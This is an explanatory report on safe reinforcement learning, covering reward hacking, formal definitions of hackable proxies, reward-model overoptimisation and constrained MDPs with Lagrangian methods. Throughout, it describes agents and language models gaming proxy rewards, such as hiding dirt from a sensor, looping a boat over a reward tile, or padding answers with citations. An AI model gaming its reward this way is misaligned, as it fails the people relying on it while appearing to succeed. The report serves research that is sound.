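# Safe Reinforcement Learning: Reward Hacking, Constraints and Robustness as One Problem

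## What does safe reinforcement learning try to prevent?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of training computer systems by trial and error. Designers let the system act, score the results numerically, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent, without showing it correct answers. Researchers have used RL to build programs that play Go and StarCraft, to control robots, and to fit language models to people's preferences.

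Safe reinforcement learning deals with the harm that reinforcement learning can cause. In the broad sense, it has three aims. The system should pursue the goal its designers intended, even though the score captures that goal imperfectly. It should stay within stated limits on harm. It should also keep doing both when conditions change. Many researchers use the term only for the second aim.

### The basic vocabulary

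In reinforcement learning, the system that learns is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and it may assign probabilities to several actions. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) recommend reinforcement learning for tasks where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not, such as chess. Outside games, a goal may be obvious to people but very hard to express as a number, and this difficulty causes much of the trouble that safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent.

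An agent should care about later rewards as well as the next one, so training maximises the return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Because outcomes usually depend partly on chance, the agent aims to maximise the expected return. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

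One more quantity makes the later mathematics easier. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a at time t)

These numbers add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of the agent's discounted time. Multiplying each share by the reward for that state and action, adding the results and dividing by (1 − γ) gives the expected return. The return is therefore a weighted sum of the occupancy measure, however complicated the policy is.

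### A cleaning robot and three ways to fail

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates accidents in machine learning with a fictional office-cleaning robot. A simplified version of that robot can fail in all the ways this report covers. Its designers reward it based on a dirt sensor's readings, penalize it for breaking vases, and train it on dry floors before using it on wet ones.

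Suppose a time step lasts a minute, the robot earns a reward of 1 for every minute in which the sensor detects no dirt, and γ is 0.9. Cleaning a room properly takes five minutes. The rewards start after that, so the return is 0.9⁵ ÷ 0.1, or about 5.9. Pushing the dirt under a rug takes one minute and gives a return of 9.0, so training favours hiding the dirt. In terms of occupancy, the robot that hides dirt spends 90 per cent of its discounted time in states where the sensor detects no dirt, compared with 59 per cent for the robot that cleans.

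What the designers want is a clean floor, and a measure of that, which is usually not available for training, is the true reward. The sensor reading is a proxy reward, the signal that stands in for it. If the true reward is 1 for every minute in which the floor really is clean, hiding the dirt earns nothing. This is reward hacking: optimising a proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward or fails to serve it. (Researchers have proposed several stricter definitions, which do not quite agree.)

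Suppose instead that the robot cannot fool its sensor. A shortcut past a shelf saves one of the five minutes, which raises the return from 5.9 to about 6.6, but it breaks a vase. Breaking the vase incurs a cost, a signal separate from reward that counts harm or rule-breaking. If the designers simply subtract the cost from the reward, the shortcut remains the better policy whenever the cost lowers the return by less than about 0.66. The robot then breaks the vase, even though it cleans the floor and the sensor reports the result accurately.

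Suppose finally that the sensor works and the penalty is high enough to keep the robot away from the shelf. In training, the floors were dry, and braking half a metre before an obstacle always stopped the robot in time. On a wet floor, the same policy makes it skid into the shelf. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. The designers wrote the reward and the penalty correctly, but the transition probabilities changed.

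### How researchers came to group the three aims

Researchers did not originally group the three failures together. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe RL as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, during learning or deployment. The survey criticises the field's lack of an established taxonomy and proposes one with two branches. Some methods change the objective to worst-case return, a balance of return and risk, or return subject to constraints. Others keep the objective but change how the agent explores, for instance by having a teacher step in before a dangerous move.

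An example that García and Fernández took from earlier work by Matthias Heger shows why the objective might need changing. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another 310 + 2γ, so ordinary RL picks the first. But the first can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second never returns less than 310 + 2γ. They put methods for coping with poorly known transition probabilities under the same worst-case heading, so their 2015 overview already covered both constraints and robustness. It has no category for a reward function that is itself wrong, as in the example of dirt hidden under the rug.

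Amodei and colleagues focused on that failure a year later. They sorted accidents by where the design process broke down. The designer may have written the wrong objective, which leads to negative side effects and reward hacking. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to evaluate often. Or the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong, either through dangerous experiments, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or through distribution shift, such as applying habits learned in an office to a factory floor.

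This scheme groups the vase with the hidden dirt because an objective that covers only the task implicitly gives no weight to anything else. A designer can penalise broken vases, but nobody can list in advance every other kind of damage, such as a shorted socket or a damaged wall. The designer should have asked for something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

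### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned such problems into experiments. It presents nine environments on grids of at most ten cells by ten. Each has a visible reward function, which trains the agent, and a performance function, which the agent never observes and which scores what the designers want. In the terms used above, these are a proxy reward and a true reward. The paper calls a task a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same but something else makes the task hard.

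In the side-effects environment, for example, an agent loses a point per step on its way to a goal worth 50 points, and a box blocks its path. Pushing the box down into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, is quicker than pushing it to the side. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the quick route earns 45 in visible reward but 35 in performance, because the performance function deducts 10 for a box in a corner, while the careful route earns 43 on both. The two-point difference in visible reward is enough to lead training to the wrong route. In another environment, a boat earns 3 points each time it crosses an arrow tile in the right direction, and it can collect as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by sailing round the course.

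Leike and colleagues trained two then-standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In the side-effects and boat environments, both agents learned to score well on visible reward but did poorly on performance. They ignored whether the box could be moved back, and they shuttled back and forth in the boat environment. In the "lava world", where the safe crossing shifts by one cell between training and testing, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5 in the test, sometimes running straight into the lava. On an island where entering the water destroys the robot, both found the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. The environment supplied their distance from the water as a safety signal, but neither algorithm could use it. DeepMind's blog post on the work, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, called the failures unsurprising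 because nobody had designed these agents for such problems.

The same kind of harm can count as a specification problem or a robustness problem, depending on how much the agent has been told. The box and island tasks both ask the agent to reach a goal without doing damage. The box task counts as a specification problem because the designers left the box out of the visible reward. The island task counts as a robustness problem because its reward matches the performance measure and the agent receives the constraint as extra information.

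"AI Safety Gridworlds" also argues that specification problems deserve priority over robustness problems. A more robust agent usually collects more reward, so ordinary training tends to improve robustness, but it does not tend to correct a faulty reward function. This argument applies only if the agent keeps learning under the new conditions, and the lava-world agents had finished training when the crossing moved.

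Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran a rough test of this claim. They rewrote the gridworlds as text and tried them on four language models from 2025, without explaining the aim of each game. In the lava world, the four models' average scores ranged from −55 to −7, against a maximum of about 40. They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, which eliminated the lava-world failure. In the boat race, however, training created a gap between the visible reward and the hidden score in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, with the visible reward settling near 22 and the hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models finding the shuttling trick at once and never sampling a full lap.

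This supports the 2017 argument, except on the island, where reward and performance coincide but training still settled on a bad policy. Most of the trained models there learned to walk into the water, because a short episode that ends in drowning incurs fewer step penalties than a long one spent wandering. It is also fair to object that an agent can hardly be expected to achieve an aim it does not know. To test this, Çağatan and Zhao told one large model to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still far below the 48 that a sister model, which reasons at length before each move, scored without that instruction. Withholding the aim therefore explains much of the failure, but not all of it.

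### From a threefold scheme to constrained RL

DeepMind soon expanded its two categories to three. In September, Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* a scheme by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has adopted the same three headings. It defines specification as whether behaviour matches the designer's intentions, robustness as whether a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance as whether human operators can analyse and understand it. Limits on harm now fall under robustness. Assurance is not a training target, because it concerns people's ability to check an agent.

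In November 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, all at OpenAI, proposed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the field standardise on constrained RL. Dario Amodei had also been the first author of "Concrete Problems". In constrained RL, designers specify safety separately from the task, usually as a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping expected cost at or below a threshold.

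They give two reasons not to fold harm into the reward. First, designers have no formula for calculating, before training, the penalty that will produce the level of safety they want. In the robot example, a penalty of 0.66 deters a shortcut that saves one minute, but a shortcut that saves two minutes needs a penalty of about 1.39, and the designers may not know which shortcuts exist. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even if a fixed penalty eventually produces a careful policy, it doesn't prevent the robot from breaking vases while it learns.

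Ray and colleagues also considered an objection to their own proposal. Somebody has to write the cost function and can get it wrong, so constraints might only move the problem of matching an agent to its users' intentions into the cost function. They replied that designers can learn costs from human data, as they do rewards, and conjectured that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against striking people holds whatever a robot is assembling. The conjecture seems plausible for rules of this sort, but it doesn't answer the objection when the costs leave out a harm altogether. The proposal also addressed only safe exploration, which is one part of safety.

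### The narrow sense and the broad sense

In the technical literature, researchers now usually use "safe RL" in its narrow sense, to mean constrained RL. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls safe RL "inherently a broad concept" but surveys only constraints. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) equates safety with constraints and treats robustness as a separate property of a policy. The safe RL chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on constrained MDPs. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes safe RL as constrained decision making and covers human preferences under another heading.

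Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also define the term broadly. They call it "heavily overloaded" and identify four meanings in use: consistent performance in varied conditions, respect for constraints, agreement with the true objective, and openness to human intervention. Their definition includes all four. The first three correspond to the aims of robustness, limits on harm, and faithfulness to the intended goal.

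Writers who call an agent safe should say which sense they mean, because the difference matters to readers. A robot that sweeps all its dirt under the rug but never touches a vase is safe in the narrow sense. A robot that will skid on the first wet floor also counts as safe in that sense, judging by its training. Since the narrow sense already has an exact name, constrained RL, "safe RL" can reasonably stand for the broad one.

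The broad sense is still a framing rather than a theory. Constrained RL has an agreed mathematical definition and decades of results, while the broad sense has a list of aims and the observation that rewards, costs and transition probabilities all belong to one decision problem. We still have to test whether a method or guarantee developed for one aim helps with the others. The gridworld results give some reason for caution, since the same training that fixed the failure in the lava world produced the gap in the boat race.

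## When does maximising a proxy reward make things worse?

Almost every proxy reward differs from the true reward, but a difference does no harm by itself. If a proxy always equals the true reward plus 10, every number is wrong, yet the output with the highest proxy reward is still the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an example of this kind to show that the harm depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. Researchers have formalised this in two main ways. The first is to check whether the two rewards ever rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The second is to check whether training on the proxy leaves the designers worse off than they would be with a policy they already had.

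### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the expected return of a policy π under each reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

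Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Under this definition, an unhackable proxy may give the same return to two policies that differ in true return.

A proxy is unhackable if it is equivalent to the true reward, meaning that it ranks all policies in the same order, or if it is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same reward. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a useful proxy can be unhackable without being either equivalent or trivial.

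Suppose an office has two rooms. Cleaning the first is worth 1 point and cleaning the second is worth 2, but only the first has a dirt sensor, so the proxy counts only that room.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean both rooms | 3 | 1 |
| B: clean only the room without a sensor | 2 | 0 |
| C: stay on the charger | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at the start, then follow A or C | 1.5 | 0.5 |

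If the robot can choose only among A, B and C, the proxy is unhackable. It doesn't distinguish B from C, but no switch among the three raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. If the robot can also toss a coin, the proxy becomes hackable, because switching from B to the coin toss raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1.5.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. In any finite MDP, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on that full set are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with close enough action probabilities.

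Increasing a proxy's expected return can lower the true return because each return is a weighted sum of occupancies. Each reward therefore has one direction in the space of occupancy measures along which its return rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ at all, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and an open set of policies leaves room for steps in every direction. The proxy avoids this problem only if the two directions coincide, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically.

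The condition on the policy set is easy to meet. It holds for the set of all policies that choose actions based on the current state, the set of policies whose proxy return is within some fixed distance of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies when a designer considers only well-trained agents.

In a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent, as long as at least two of the policies have different occupancy measures. The deterministic policies of a finite MDP form such a set. Finding a suitable proxy can still be delicate. In the same paper's example of a household robot, the proxy gives 1 point for each of three rooms cleaned. This proxy is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the third room is worth 3 points, the proxy is hackable,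 because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning only the third, although the first two are together worth only 2.5.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with low proxy return and high true return counts against the proxy, even if training would never find that policy. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable pair of rewards also need not lead to actual hacking. The theorem does show that designers can't rely on choosing a simplified reward and optimising it without any other safeguard. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit the available policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or use methods that don't rely on maximising a reward.

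### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from unreasonable ones. The negative of the true reward is hackable, but nobody would call it a proxy. They argue that designers imagine typical behaviour and pick a signal that tracks the goal under it. Average traffic speed, for example, is a fair guide to commuting times as long as people drive as they usually do.

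The typical behaviour comes from a reference policy, a known and acceptable policy such as a model of human driving. Let d_ref(s, a) be its occupancy measure, P the proxy reward and T the true reward. The correlation is

r = the sum over all s and a of d_ref(s, a) × [(P(s, a) − P̄) ÷ σ_P] × [(T(s, a) − T̄) ÷ σ_T]

Here P̄ and T̄ are the average rewards under the reference policy, and σ_P and σ_T are the standard deviations. A signal is a correlated proxy if r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

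The correlation can also break down because the formula weights each state and action by how often the reference policy visits it. A state that the policy never visits has no influence on r, however wrong the proxy is there. If the reference policy is the office robot that cleans properly in five minutes, the two rewards agree in every state it visits, so the correlation is 1. The robot that hides the dirt under the rug spends most of its time in a state that this policy never enters, where the sensor still gives a reward of 1 but the true reward is 0.

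Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five settings. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone produced a much worse result than the reference policy. The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
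|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The trained policies usually reached states and took actions that were very unlikely under the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, the controlled cars stopped on the on-ramp and blocked it, which human drivers rarely do. This explanation has led to training methods that keep a policy near the reference policy or, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), train it against a set of sufficiently correlated proxies.

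### Hard cases for both definitions

Some exploits do almost no harm. Suppose the office robot sweeps the dirt under the rug, then lifts the rug and cleans properly, so that the floor is clean after six minutes. Its average true reward is 0.53. This is reward hacking compared with the five-minute cleaner, at 0.59, although the only damage is a minute's delay, but not compared with an older robot that takes ten minutes, at 0.35. Hackability doesn't depend on which robot is the baseline, but it doesn't measure the size of the harm either. The sensor reading and the true reward form a hackable pair whether the robot retrieves the dirt or leaves it under the rug.

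Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticise both definitions. They argue that one relies on a freely chosen reference policy and a single threshold, which cannot separate slightly worse from disastrous. They also argue that hackability doesn't settle whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or detrimental. They propose measuring harm on a scale with two fixed points: the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to people's preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the first point but stays far above the second. The scale measures how bad a result is, whatever caused it, so it complements a definition of reward hacking but can't replace one.

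Reward hacking differs from incompetence. A robot whose training failed may bump around the office, earning little from the sensor and cleaning nothing. Hackability is a property of two rewards, so it doesn't depend on how the robot behaves. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the robot could count as a reward hacker, because it was trained on the proxy and its true return is below that of the reference policy. Marklund and colleagues also require the policy to beat the reference policy on the proxy, which seems a worthwhile addition because it excludes plain failure. Reward hacking also differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal once conditions change.

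The most difficult case is a proxy that is wrong only in rare states. One such state can be enough to make the proxy hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, yet it barely lowers the correlation with the true reward. If the reference policy spends 59 per cent of its time with a clean floor, 40 per cent with a dirty one and 1 per cent with dirt hidden under the rug, r is still about 0.98, but the best policy for the proxy hides the dirt under the rug. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of safety if the agent can seek out the states where the proxy is wrong.

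Whether it finds them depends on the training method. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the usual method for language models, which raises the probability of outputs that score above average. It proves that if the proxy is wrong only on outputs that are sufficiently improbable at the start, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. The proof covers a simplified policy answering a single prompt. The maximum starting probability allowed for those outputs also shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the guarantee soon becomes weak.

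Shang and colleagues also found that some proxy errors help. A policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs because they are common and score slightly above average, so a proxy that scores them too low can speed up progress towards the best ones. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that when rare errors do cause harm, correcting the reward for a few transitions may be enough to restore optimal behaviour.

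### Kinds of error and the capability of the agent

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how the damage from maximising a proxy depends on the agent. They built nine faulty proxies in four simulations and sorted the faults into three kinds. Their traffic simulation, in which the designers want short commutes and little acceleration, illustrates all three.

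- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance, for instance by penalising acceleration too lightly.
- Ontological error: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- Scope error: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, such as speed near the merge only.

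They then varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. As the networks grew, the proxy reward tended to rise, and for five of the nine proxies the true reward fell. Those five were one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. Nine proxies are too few to rank the kinds of error, but the results suggest that getting the weights slightly wrong often doesn't make the true reward fall.

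The fall was sudden for four proxies. When average speed was the proxy for commuting time, smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the controlled cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck. The flaw in the reward was there from the start and did little damage until an agent was capable enough to exploit it. Pan and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions and warn that designers can't foresee them by extrapolating from weaker agents. They tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

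Network size was one of several measures of capability. Finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in a pandemic simulation. In the Atari game Riverraid, larger networks did no harm with a misweighted proxy, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward. However, greater capability does not always lower the true reward. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks trained on this proxy flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

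Most of these proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even in agents that hacked them. The exception was average speed in the merging task, which Pan and colleagues found to be negatively correlated with the true reward across whole runs of their agents. Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive correlation for speed and commuting time across the individual steps of a human-like driver, so these correlations are hard to interpret without knowing whose behaviour they describe.

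The two teams also disagree about what the true reward is in the glucose simulation. Pan and colleagues assume a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, so the health-risk score is the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the patient's health as the true reward and use a proxy that favours saving money on insulin. Hackability is symmetric, so whether the pair of rewards is hackable doesn't depend on which one is called the true reward, and no definition can settle which one the designers ought to want.

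*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, but proves conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Under those conditions, random behaviour is safe because doing great damage takes skill. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and gives valuable results. How far real systems meet the conditions is an open question, but experiments on language models show an intermediate optimum of this sort.

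### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured how maximising a proxy reward can lower the true reward. Developers often train language models to score well on a reward model, which is itself trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, and called it the gold reward. As proxies, they used smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on labels from the larger one.

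They optimised against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

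best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, half the distance at which its gain falls back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37 per cent of the distance at which its own gain falls back to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

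Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same breakdown in unfamiliar situations. Noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would waste some effort on the noise, but the true reward would keep rising.

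Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data gave better results, while a KL divergence penalty only had the same effect as stopping early. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting points. This seems to conflict with the findings of Pan and colleagues, but Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes and compared them at equal distances, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents after training. Gao and colleagues also calculated that retraining the reward model k times during training should add βd log k to the final gold reward, so each extra round would help less than the last. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

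Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern for rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent.

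The true reward does not always rise before it falls. In the legal-reasoning experiment of *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.44 and then 0.33 over the first three checkpoints, while the proxy reward increased. The trained model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. "Optimizing the Score" lists four possible patterns for the true reward: steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Stopping training early therefore helps only if the true reward improves at first.

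The most substantial update concerns how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as a choice among answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, the gain in true reward is at most

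σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Designers should therefore let K grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. Log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, but M and its square root fitted much worse. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

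These experiments, like those of 2022, use a large reward model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and the experiments leave out this further source of error.

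## How do explicit cost constraints work?

The agents in the last two sections mostly maximised a single number, so they were not penalised for any harm it left out. Constrained RL puts a separate limit on harm.

### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with two additions, a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and J_c(π) for its expected total cost, with later costs discounted in the same way as later rewards. The problem is then to

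maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose the office robot's shortcut past the shelf always breaks a vase in the first minute, which incurs a cost of 1. The designers tolerate one broken vase for every four rooms cleaned, so d is 0.25.

| Policy | Expected return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the careful route | 5.90 | 0 |
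| Always take the shortcut | 6.56 | 1 |
| Take the shortcut one time in four, at random | 6.07 | 0.25 |

The shortcut breaks the limit and the careful route leaves the allowance unused, so the best policy chooses randomly between them. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP may not. The robot sometimes breaks vases because the designers gave it an allowance and the optimal policy uses all of it. If they want no broken vases, they need to set d to 0.

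When the problem is small and its transition probabilities are known, a computer can solve it exactly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which treats the occupancy measure as the unknown. Return and cost are both weighted sums of occupancies, so the task becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. A set of equations ensures that the agent enters each state as often as the transition probabilities imply.

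### The Lagrangian method

In most applications the designers don't know the transition probabilities, and the policy is a neural network. The usual approach is to replace the limit with a price on cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary RL problem with the reward r − λc, because the term λd is the same for every policy. Training alternates between two steps:

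1. Adjust the policy to increase its expected return under the reward r − λc.
2. Measure the policy's cost and update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)), where α is a step size.

The weight on the cost penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, uses the same idea.

Suppose that α is 0.1, λ starts at 0, and the robot learns the best policy for each value of λ before λ changes. At first the robot takes the shortcut, and each round raises λ by 0.075. After nine rounds λ is 0.675, more than the 0.656 that the shortcut is worth, so the robot switches to the careful route. This lowers λ to 0.65, and the robot switches back. From then on it repeats a cycle of one round with the shortcut and three without. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 0.25, but the robot never learns the one-in-four policy,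 and it breaks a vase in each of the first nine rounds.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this happens more generally. They studied long-run average rewards. If an agent keeps updating the multiplier while it acts, its behaviour satisfies the constraints in the long run, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. But designers can't stop updating the multiplier and rely on the latest policy. In their example, an agent moves among three places and must maximise its time at one while spending at least a third of its time at each of the other two. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each place solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do so. They therefore make the multiplier an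 input to the policy and keep updating the multiplier after training.

### Why pricing gives the right value

For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the highest value of L is at least the best constrained return, because L is at least as large as the return for every policy within the limit. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best constrained return. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best constrained return. For the robot, the bound is the larger of 5.905 + 0.25λ (the careful route) and 6.561 − 0.75λ (the shortcut). It is lowest at λ = 0.656, where both equal 6.07. The one-in-four policy has exactly this return, so the gap is zero.

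Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is always zero if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. Return is a non-convex function of action probabilities, so the proof uses occupancy measures instead. Any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some third policy. So if one policy has a return of 6 at a cost of 0.2 and another has a return of 8 at a cost of 0.4, some policy has a return of 7 at a cost of 0.3. The best return, plotted against the cost limit, is therefore a concave curve, meaning its slope never increases. At each point of such a curve, a straight line can touch it without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

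Paternain and colleagues also showed that the duality gap stays small for neural networks that can closely approximate every policy. The theorem assumes a single fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which uncertainty about the transition probabilities makes the gap positive.

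### Constraints or fixed penalties

Ray and colleagues objected to subtracting a fixed penalty λc from the reward because nobody can calculate the right λ before training, even if one exists. Knowing it may not be enough either. The robot breaks a vase in every room if λ is below 0.656 and in none if λ is above it. At exactly 0.656, all mixtures of the two routes are equally good, so no λ reliably makes the robot break a vase in just one room out of four.

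In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found a similar jump when they rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned high rewards but ran up massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A limit is easier to choose than a penalty weight because it is in units people understand, and they can check it after training by counting the broken vases.

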